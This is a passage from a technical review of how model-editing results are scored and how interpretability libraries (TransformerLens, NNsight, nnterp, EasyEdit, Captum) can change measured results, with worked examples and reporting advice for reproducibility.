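All the rules so far check whether the model produces the new answer when asked for it. They don't check whether it holds back that answer when it would be wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "not" to the prompt, the edit or both. For the fact that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English (it was French), a model edited with the ordinary statement should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". These are their results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by exact match:

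| Edit | Test prompt | Gives the edited answer, CounterFact | Gives the edited answer, Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4% | 6.2% |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8% | 73.7% |
| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5% | 43.6% |

In the second and fourth rows, a model that had learned the meaning of the edit would score close to zero. The fourth row is more worrying because the edit stated that the language was *not* English, and the model usually answered "English" anyway. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing mostly ties a name to an answer, regardless of the words between them.

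They also write that all nine methods they tested "collapse entirely" on all four datasets, but one result doesn't fit that. On Wiki-CounterFact, models edited with ordinary statements gave the edited answer to a negated question only 6.2% of the time. The scoring rule matters here too. Under the probability comparison, the figure is 80.3%, because in most cases the model wrote something else entirely but still ranked the new answer above the old one.

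Language models may handle "not" badly even before they are edited. The results cover only edited models, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from editing.

The other test asks the edited model whether a statement of the new fact is true. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, MEMIT scored 98.2% on exact match and 64.6% on this test. AlphaEdit scored lower on exact match (95.6%) but higher on this test (76.5%). However, the test contains no false statements, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. That could explain an odd result for EMMET on another dataset, MQuAKE. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EMMET produced the new answer only 38.2% of the time but scored 74.1% on the true-or-false test, where no other method scored above 19%.

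In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them with multiple-choice questions instead. They asked the model to choose between its old answer and the new one on the basis of its "own memories". They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from a list.

| Editor | Token match, teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | Judge | Chooses the new answer |
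|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

Teacher forcing puts AlphaEdit and UltraEdit six points apart, and multiple choice puts them 42 points apart. UltraEdit is hardly better than no editing at all on the multiple-choice test. (Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fall below the unedited model, presumably in a version of the test that also offers an "uncertain" option.)

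The title's claim that these models "didn't learn" goes further than the evidence. Multiple choice shows the model the old answer, which may lead the model to choose it again, and the question looks nothing like the prompt used for the edit. The edit may simply have failed to generalize to a new format. Either way, the edit is inadequate for someone who needs the model to use the fact in different settings.

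A passage supporting the old answer easily overrode even AlphaEdit's edits. When the researchers added one, the edited model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model (14.0%).

### What each rule is good for

The stricter rules better predict what a user will see, but they discard information that the older rules keep. Suppose an edit raises the new answer's probability from 0.01% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 45%. Under free generation with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), this edit scores zero, the same as an edit that did nothing. A probability score shows that the edit nearly worked, which researchers need to know when they study where a model stores facts or tune a new method.

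Scoring by probabilities also doesn't require the model to follow instructions or stop generating on time, so it suits older models such as GPT-J. Gu and colleagues left GPT-J out because it follows instructions too poorly for their tests.

The size of the gap between the new and old answers' probabilities is more informative than a yes-or-no score. Gu and colleagues report this gap as a difference in log-probability. UltraEdit's average of 2.95 means that the new answer is typically about 19 times as probable as the old one, and RLEdit's 8.17 means about 3,500 times. The probability rule counts both as successes. Yet RLEdit did only slightly better than UltraEdit at multiple choice, so even a large gap doesn't guarantee that the model will use the fact in another format.

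Teacher forcing checks each position in an answer separately, so it shows whether an edit stored the rest of a long answer even if the model gets the first word wrong. Free generation may reveal nothing about the rest in that case. Teacher forcing also takes little compute and doesn't require deciding when to stop generating. Its main weakness is that some tokens are easy to guess. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question. Reporting the unedited model's score alongside the edited one would show how much of the score comes from such guesses.

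Exact match in free generation is easy to reproduce and tests what the model writes, but it rejects "MIT" when the dataset has the full name. Substring match can accept a list of aliases and find the answer within a full sentence, but Pohl and colleagues found that false matches began to increase once the text was longer than about 30 tokens. In one of their examples, GPT-J had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome, which substring match counted as a success.

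A judge model can handle both synonyms and irrelevant mentions, but some judges are better than others. Pohl and colleagues had people rate 200 answers, most of them chosen because the expected words appeared late in the text. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human raters on 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the dataset, and substring match agreed on 88% to 92%. Mistral-7B agreed on only 63% to 76%, so a weak judge can be worse than substring match.

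## Does the library that exposes a model's internals change the result?

The library can change the result without changing any of the model's answers. Attribution to internal components measures how much one part of a network, such as an attention head, contributed to the output. Both this kind of attribution and model editing need access to the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the model runs. A library may rewrite the weights when it loads them, so two libraries can produce identical outputs but different internal values.

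### Reimplementing the model or wrapping it

Hugging Face's transformers library, the usual source of open language models, has separate code for each architecture. For several years, researchers had two main ways to access these models' internals. TransformerLens loaded the published weights into its own implementation, which used the same names for the parts of every model. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code and lets the user read or overwrite internal values as the model runs.

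*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a tradeoff between TransformerLens and NNsight. TransformerLens code written for GPT-2 also works on Llama, but someone has to reimplement each new architecture, and the copy may differ slightly from the original. NNsight preserves the model's exact behavior but inherits Hugging Face's inconsistent names, so GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. Any change to the Hugging Face code can also break an experiment.

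TransformerLens' copies of models have sometimes been faulty. Version 2.2.0 "greatly improves model accuracy across the board", according to its changelog, so earlier versions must have matched the originals less closely. Version 2.15.1 fixed how the library encoded word positions in Llama, according to TransformerLens' *Releases* page. A reader's comment under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading a GPT-2 without its normalization layers. The user had to reset a constant in those layers by hand because TransformerLens overwrote it.

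Current versions of TransformerLens no longer work this way. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced a new loader called TransformerBridge. Larson, who maintains the library, explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that the loader keeps the Hugging Face code and wraps it in the familiar interface. It supports 48 architectures, and a test suite compares its outputs with those of the Hugging Face model for each one. The old loader, HookedTransformer, still works, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

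"We used TransformerLens" can therefore mean either of two implementations. Staying with the old one to keep results stable is also risky, because the developers have suspended its acceptance tests. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing* page, changes to its internals therefore go in "essentially untested" at that level. Changes in Hugging Face's code can now affect the bridge, as they could always affect NNsight.

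### Same outputs, different internals

HookedTransformer also transforms the model's weights by default, while the bridge leaves them as published unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page and the project's notes, *further comments*, explain four default steps, none of which changes the model's predictions in exact arithmetic.

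LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a layer's input, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. The last two operations are linear, so TransformerLens merges, or "folds", them into the layer that follows. Zennit can do something similar before it runs LRP. Suppose LayerNorm multiplies a value of 1 by 2, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. The next layer receives 2 and returns 6. After folding, it receives 1, multiplies it by 6 and still returns 6.

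Attribution by the gradient at the layer's input gives 3 in the original model and 6 in the folded one, while activation times gradient gives 6 in both. Edits don't transfer directly between the two models. Setting the folded layer's weight to 9 would make it return 9, but the same weight would make the original layer return 18.

Each component of a model adds its output to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the average whenever a later layer reads the stream, so TransformerLens subtracts it from each component's output in advance. An output of (5, 3) becomes (1, −1), and its length falls from 5.8 to 1.4. A researcher who ranks components by the length of their outputs could therefore get a different order. If a model uses RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the average, this step can change the model's predictions.

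**Centering the output scores.** A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities, so TransformerLens shifts the logits to average zero. This can change which component looks most important. Suppose a model chooses among three cities, and two heads supply all the logits:

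| | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, original weights | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Head B, original weights | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Head A, centered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B, centered | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The model gives Paris a probability of 91% whether the loader keeps the original weights or centers them. With the original weights, head A contributes most to the Paris logit, although it does nothing to favor Paris. With centered weights, attribution assigns the entire contribution to head B. Attributing the difference between the Paris and London logits avoids this problem, because head A contributes 0 and head B contributes 3 with either loader.

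An attention head averages values from earlier tokens, with attention weights that sum to 1. A bias included in every value therefore comes through the average unchanged, whatever the text. TransformerLens folds value biases by moving this constant out of the head and into the bias of the whole attention layer.

The developers have a good case for these steps, because most of what the steps remove or move doesn't help explain why the model chose one token over another. The processed values are therefore usually easier to interpret. But mixing processed and unprocessed values is risky. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the old names for internal values still work on the bridge. A script that reads `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` will run without an error after the upgrade, but it will return unprocessed values instead of processed ones unless the user also turns on compatibility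 mode.

Rounding also limits the claim that outputs stay the same. Rounding errors are normally tiny, as in the earlier comparison of CPUs and GPUs, but in Mixtral a small error can change which few of the model's subnetworks, called experts, process a token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports that in half precision, the absolute error in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 compared with the default model. It recommends using higher precision or skipping the weight processing.

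### When the first element changes its meaning

An experiment that runs the original code can still be affected by updates to that code. Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple (a fixed-length sequence) whose first element held the activations. Dumas reports that since version 4.54 of transformers they have returned the activations directly, as a tensor (an array of numbers), and that this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* release notes list six breaking changes but don't include this one.

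The bugs were silent because `output[0]` is valid code in both cases. On a tuple, it selects the activations for the whole batch of prompts. On a tensor, it selects the first prompt. Take two prompts of three tokens each, with two numbers per token:

- Prompt 1: (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6)
- Prompt 2: (7, 8), (9, 10), (11, 12)

| Code | Result with a tuple | Result with a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Both prompts | Prompt 1 only |
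| `output[0][:, -1]` | Last token of each prompt: (5, 6) and (11, 12) | Last number of each token in prompt 1: 2, 4, 6 |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | Last token of each prompt: (5, 6) and (11, 12) | Error |
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Sets both prompts to zero | Sets only prompt 1 to zero |

The error in the third row is the best outcome because it alerts the researcher to the problem. The last row is worse because the mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose zeroing a layer lowers the probability of the right answer by 40 percentage points on every prompt. In a batch of 32, the old code would now change only the first prompt, so the average drop would be 1.25 points, and the researcher might conclude that the layer hardly matters. Testing the code on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the first prompt would be the whole batch.

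NNsight's own GPT-2 examples show the same shift. An older README from NDIF, the group behind the library, zeroes a layer with `output[0][:] = 0`. The page for version 0.8.4, NDIF's *nnsight* (November 2026), uses `output[:] = 0`. Code that accesses the output of GPT-2's attention modules still needs the `[0]`, because those modules still return tuples.

Dumas built nnterp to deal with this. It is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives the parts of more than 50 model variants the same names. `model.layers_output[5]` returns the activations themselves whether the underlying layer produces a tuple or a tensor. When a user loads a model, nnterp runs four kinds of test:

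- Do the modules' outputs have the expected shapes?
- Do the attention weights sum to 1?
- Does changing an activation change the model's output?
- Does skipping layers preserve causality?

According to Dumas, the tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. The shape test seems the most useful because, in the example above, zeroing only the first prompt would still change the output, so a test that checked only whether the output changed would pass.

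The documentation for nnterp says that if an untested architecture loads successfully, it is "probably working correctly". That's reasonable for names and shapes, but the paper describes the tests more cautiously, as sanity checks that could miss subtle bugs. Access to attention weights is the most fragile part because it depends on variable names inside Hugging Face's code. It also requires a slower attention implementation.

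A library update can change the numbers as well as the format they are returned in. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, includes code that tries to restore how version 4.50.0 set which tokens the model attends to. A paper that gives its NNsight version but not its transformers version therefore doesn't fully identify the code that ran the model.

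### How to switch off the rest of the model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) defines a circuit as a small part of a network that is responsible for a specific behavior. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off (ablate) everything else and measure how much of the behavior remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) found that this measurement depends on the ablation method. Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on one other prompt. This is similar to choosing what to fill in for missing pixels, except that the missing values are inside the model.

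A simple additive model shows how much the choice can matter, and how it interacts with weight processing. Suppose the circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and one head outside it contributes 2, for a total of 5. Of the head's 2, a constant value bias supplies 1.5. The head averages 1.8 over many prompts, and on the other prompt it contributes 1. The circuit's score is the share of the original 5 that remains:

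| Replacement for the head's output | Original weights | Value bias folded into the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60% | 90% |
| Average over many prompts | 96% | 96% |
| Value on one other prompt | 80% | 80% |

With the original weights, the same circuit scores from 60% to 96%. All of these scores are valid, because each replacement for a head's output tests something different. Replacing the output with zero removes everything the head does, including what it does on every prompt. Replacing it with its average keeps what is the same on every prompt and removes only what is specific to this one. Replacing it with its value from another prompt tests whatever differs between the two prompts.

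The result in the top row also depends on the loader. After folding, the 1.5 is part of the layer's bias, so it remains when the researcher zeroes the head. A circuit could gain 30 points just from using HookedTransformer instead of the bridge. Folding doesn't affect the other two replacements, because they carry the same constant as the original output. It also makes no difference if the researcher zeroes the entire attention layer, including its bias.

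*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) offers several of these choices in a library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Nadaf built it on Hugging Face's code because TransformerLens's main tools are designed for models that output a score for every token, while a reward model outputs a single number. A user can zero a layer's output or swap it between a preferred and a rejected answer. Putting the rejected answer's activations into the preferred one tests whether the layer is necessary for the high score, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. An optional check flags replacements that are far from the model's normal activations, since a large effect may then come from giving later layers unusual input.

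Nadaf also compared swapping with direct attribution, which splits the final score into each layer's contribution, in two reward models with about 695 pairs of answers for each. The average rank correlation between a layer's attribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. The layers with the largest attributions were therefore no more likely than others to have large effects, and in one model they were somewhat less likely.

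Attribution and swapping can disagree about how much a layer matters, and both calculations can be correct. An early layer may add almost nothing directly to the final score but supply information that every later layer uses, so its attribution is small but swapping it has a large effect. A late layer may add a lot to the score, but swapping it changes little if other layers make up for its loss.

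## Do shared libraries make results more reproducible?

Shared libraries make published numbers easier to reproduce, but one mistake in a library can affect many papers. The affected papers then agree with one another, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

### What sharing code fixes

A team without a shared library has to reimplement every method it compares against, and a rival method may score poorly only because the team implemented it badly. EasyEdit reduces this risk by running every method through the same kind of function, which takes a model and a list of edits and returns the edited model and the original weights. The evaluation code can then treat all methods alike. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used EasyEdit to test eight editing methods on six datasets, all with the same Llama 2 chat model.

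Popular libraries also get repaired. EasyEdit's developers credit one user with helping to fix a bug in their KnowEdit results and another with advice that led to a better fine-tuning method. Akshat Gupta's group contributed the code for r-ROME. A lot of research code has nobody to do this work. In December 2022, Le and colleagues looked at the commits and releases of 17 toolkits for evaluating explanations and scored how actively each was maintained, from 0 to 5. Captum and Quantus got 5, but seven got 2 or less.

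### A baseline that everyone ran badly

Fine-tuning, or ordinary further training on the new facts, has long had a reputation as a poor way to edit a model. Much of that reputation comes from how editing researchers implemented it.

One common version of fine-tuning, FT-L, trains the model using only its prediction at the last token. In March 2024, EasyEdit added an alternative called FT-M, which trains on the whole answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ZsRE, FT-L succeeded on 53.93% of edits and FT-M on 99.98%.

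Those tests measured each edit by itself. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined existing code and found that FT-M was still at a disadvantage when there were many edits. Fine-tuning normally goes through the whole dataset several times, but the editing versions trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back.

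Training a model on each fact only once can leave an earlier fact wrong. For example, a model might have two weights that both start at zero. Fact A has the key (1, 0), fact B has the key (0.6, 0.8), and both have a target value of 1. Learning A changes the weights to (1, 0). The smallest change that then teaches B moves the weights to (1.24, 0.32), which raises the output for A to 1.24. Each further round through both facts removes 64% of the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 0.5), which give the correct output for both facts.

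Yang and colleagues changed only the order of training and kept the other settings the same. These are the reliability scores on ZsRE before and after the change. (AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.)

| Model | FT-M | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.3% → 99.7% | 3.8% → 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% → 100.0% | 2.5% → 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% → 99.8% | 3.4% → 90.6% |

They also split 1,000 edits into five groups and tracked each one. With the old order, 96% of the last group worked at the end of training, but only 51% of the first. With the standard order, all five groups ended at 97% or higher.

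The old order has some justification, because it imitates edits arriving one at a time. Yang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive that way, and that a user could retrain on all the edits so far whenever a new one came in. Their own method takes about 0.27 seconds per edit on LLaMA-3-8B, so if training time grows in proportion to the number of edits, retraining after every one of 3,000 edits would take about two weeks. Collecting edits into small batches, which they also suggest, would save most of that time. For a benchmark that supplies all its edits together, I think they're right that the old order made fine-tuning look worse than it is.

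Earlier editing code also left out the end-of-sequence token, which teaches a model to stop after its answer. Yang and colleagues link this omission to the irrelevant or incorrect text that edited models often produce after the right answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, that extra text accounted for most of the drop in many methods' scores, so part of the drop may come from a shared training omission rather than the methods themselves.

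Treating every method the same way isn't always fair. Yang and colleagues used each method's official settings, changing only the batch size and adding a stop token. In their tests, AlphaEdit's reliability on ZsRE was 2.7% with Qwen2.5-7B after 3,000 edits. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reports 82.4% for the same method, model and dataset after 2,000 edits. The two studies scored the answers differently, but a gap of about 80 points suggests that AlphaEdit's settings suited the model in only one of them.

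### Why a wrapper is not an independent check

Peter and colleagues mapped which time-series toolkits depend on which other libraries. The table shows how many attribution methods and metrics each toolkit implements itself and how many it takes from elsewhere.

| Toolkit | Methods, own code | Methods, reused | Metrics, own code | Metrics, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSInterpret | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
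| tsCaptum | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantus | 0 | 26 | 36 | 0 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| XTSC-Bench | 0 | 16 | 0 | 11 |

Sixty-six of the 92 methods listed are reused code. Quantus takes its methods from Captum, Zennit and tf-explain. XTSC-Bench takes its metrics from Quantus and builds on TSInterpret. TSInterpret gets Integrated Gradients (IG) from Captum. An error in Captum could therefore reach four of the six toolkits: TSInterpret, tsCaptum, Quantus and XTSC-Bench.

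Suppose any implementation of a method has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake. If a wrapper gives the same result as the library it calls, the chance is still 10%, because the mistake would appear in both. If a separately written library gives the same result, the chance falls to about 1%, because beforehand there was an 81% chance that both were right and at most a 1% chance that both contained the same mistake. This assumes that the two sets of developers make mistakes independently, which isn't always true. For example, Captum and tangermeme have separate code for DeepLIFT, but both failed to handle the same custom layer.

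The map also shows why counting toolkits is a poor way to settle a disagreement. In the ECG test, Captum's IG and Zennit's IG gave almost unrelated rankings. A researcher who also ran IG in XTSC-Bench would probably get Captum's ranking again. Two of the three toolkits would then agree, but the repeated ranking would add no evidence. Quantus wraps both libraries, so its result could depend on which one the user calls.

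Wrappers can still differ from the code they wrap. tsCaptum divides a time series into chunks to save computation, and TSInterpret rescales its scores by default. A mismatch with the underlying library therefore points to something the wrapper added. Wrappers can also become outdated. When Peter and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025, XTSC-Bench had not been updated for more than two years.

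Model editing has the same problem. EasyEdit reuses code from ROME, GRACE and other methods, so it inherited the mismatch in ROME.

### The same library at different times

EasyEdit's change log includes three changes that affect how to read its scores:

- On January 24, 2024, the developers reported the MEND evaluation fix, which had only a slight effect.
- On November 19, 2024, they replaced the main results table in Zhang and colleagues' paper. They had improved AdaLoRA and fixed "computational bugs" related to ROME and MEMIT. The table's caption in the paper gives the same reasons.
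- On March 4, 2025, they added the free-generation evaluation from *The Mirage of Model Editing* alongside teacher forcing.

The November change was large. The next table compares the old results, from EasyEdit's June 2024 README, with the new ones for WikiData_recent, a set of facts added to Wikidata after July 2022. Portability measures whether the model can use a new fact in related questions, such as naming the First Lady after an edit changes the president.

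| Method | Edit success, old → new | Portability, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 65.61 → 100.00 | 47.22 → 64.69 |
| MEND | 76.88 → 95.75 | 50.11 → 55.88 |
| ROME | 85.08 → 97.18 | 37.45 → 55.25 |
| MEMIT | 85.32 → 97.05 | 37.94 → 56.37 |
| FT-L | 71.18 → 55.75 | 48.71 → 40.86 |

AdaLoRA rose from sixth to first in edit success among the seven methods in both tables. ROME gained 12 points, more than the slight fluctuations the developers warn of between transformers versions and GPU models. A paper that compared ROME's score from the old table with a new method's 92% would rank the two methods in the wrong order.

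The developers' explanation doesn't cover everything in the table. It doesn't mention MEND, which gained 19 points, or FT-L, which lost 15. Other changes between June and November may be responsible, including the KnowEdit bug fixed ten days before the new table appeared. The results didn't all improve, either. ROME's locality on this dataset fell from 66.2 to 54.77. (The bugs in ROME were probably not the mismatched keys, because EasyEdit already listed r-ROME as a separate method in June, and *KnowledgeDebugger* still ran into the mismatch in 2026.)

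The corrected figures also contradict a conclusion that remains in the paper's text. Zhang and colleagues write that FT-L has better portability than ROME and MEMIT. The old figures for WikiData_recent support this, but in the new table FT-L scores below both methods on all three datasets that measure portability.

Naming the method, dataset, library and version may not be enough to identify a single result. The updated EasyEdit README has two tables that cover ZsRE with Llama 2, and ROME's locality is 99.63 in one and 53.67 in the other. The lower figure comes from KnowEdit, which reorganized and extended the original datasets.

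The March 2025 change is easier to handle because it kept the old evaluation. But a reliability score from EasyEdit can now come from either the old evaluation or the new one, so a paper has to state which it used.

### How to compare two toolkits

Before choosing a library, a researcher should write down what the number is supposed to measure. For an attribution, that means the model output, the features, the baseline and the way of removing a feature. The output is easy to overlook. A feature that raises every class's score equally gets credit if the output being explained is one class's raw score, but none if it is that class's probability. Sarpong and Commey put these checks at the start of their protocol for investigating disagreements. The next step is to measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement counts as real only if it remains after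 all these steps.

**Run a case with a known answer.** The best test cases give a different result for each likely mistake. Take $f(a,b)=a^2b$ with a baseline of (1, −1) and an input of (−1, 2). The output rises from −1 to 2, and each version of the calculation gives different attributions:

| What the library calculates | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| IG, but with a zero baseline | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
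| IG without the final multiplication | −1 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| IG with each gradient weighted by the output | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| IG with the misplaced bracket from Potts's notebook | −16 | 28 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 3 | 3 |

This works because the baseline isn't zero, one input is negative, and neither feature moves by exactly 1. The simpler model $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline would reveal only the output weighting, because the other four variants would all give (0.5, 0.5), the same as correct IG.

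Researchers should also check completeness on the real model, because it may contain a custom layer that breaks the library's calculation and that a toy function lacks. The attributions in the table above should sum to 3, so a completeness check catches every mistake except using the Shapley value. The researcher should calculate the expected total separately, using the intended baseline, because a library that wrongly used a zero baseline for both the attributions and the check would report no error.

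Completeness doesn't apply to plain gradients and many other methods. For these, Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes a test that doesn't require a known answer. The user replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and runs the attribution again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing much about what the model learned.

Two libraries that sample at random will disagree even if both are correct, so their disagreement shows a real difference only if it is larger than the disagreement between repeated runs of either one. If two SHAP implementations chose different top features for 45% of inputs on German Credit, that would be strong evidence of a real difference, because two runs of KernelSHAP disagreed only 4% of the time on that dataset. The same result would mean almost nothing on Give Me Some Credit, where two runs disagreed 43% of the time.

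Giving both libraries the same background rows or perturbations directly is more reliable than setting the same seed, because the libraries may use their random numbers in a different order. For editing, the equivalent is to use the same facts in the same order. With 1,000 separate edits and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a one-point gap between libraries tested on different facts could easily be due to chance.

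Infidelity scores varied so much between toolkits that Le and colleagues advise comparing values only within one toolkit. To compare attributions from two libraries, a researcher can therefore save both sets and score them with the same code. If a second implementation of the metric is available, the researcher can score both sets with that too. Differences between the two sets under one implementation come from the attributions, while differences between the implementations on one set come from the scoring code.

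Researchers should save the text that an edited model generates before the library restores the original weights. Anyone can then score the same answers with exact match, substring match or a judge, or with a rule devised after the experiment.

### What to report

Le and colleagues ask researchers to report the toolkit's name and version and the metric's settings. They write that comparisons between publications are "meaningless" without the toolkit and the settings. They also ask toolkit developers to test their metrics against other toolkits and the original code, and to document the settings that the original paper recommended.

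Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist goes further into the mathematics. It asks for:

- the model and output, the features and how the paper displays their scores, and the baseline;
- the way of removing features, the path or sampling method, the axioms the method satisfies, and the sample sizes and seeds;
- the result of a randomization test, a measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and any known weaknesses of the method in that setting.

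The paper's two worked examples show how short such a report can be. For IG on an image classifier, two lines are enough to repeat the attribution closely. The first lists a baseline with a 30-pixel blur, a straight path and 200 steps, and the second gives an integration error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps.

The faithfulness scores are harder to repeat. The other example reports an infidelity of 0.012 for a credit model, using random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It omits the library, the number of perturbations and whether the metric rescales the attributions, each of which can change the score. Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus for such metrics but don't ask for the toolkit's version. Le and colleagues do in their shorter list, so the two lists are best used together.

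For a wrapper, the report should give the versions of both the wrapper and the library it calls. For editing, it should also give the transformers version, the settings file, the batch size, whether the edits were sequential, and the rule for scoring and stopping the answer. Scores for the unedited model are easy to add and help readers see how much of the result comes from the edit.

Even careful studies can omit the detail a reader would need to find out why toolkits disagreed. Le and colleagues list a release number or an exact code revision for nearly all of their 17 toolkits, but not the perturbation function they used in Captum. Peter and colleagues leave out the version of SIGN-XAI-2.
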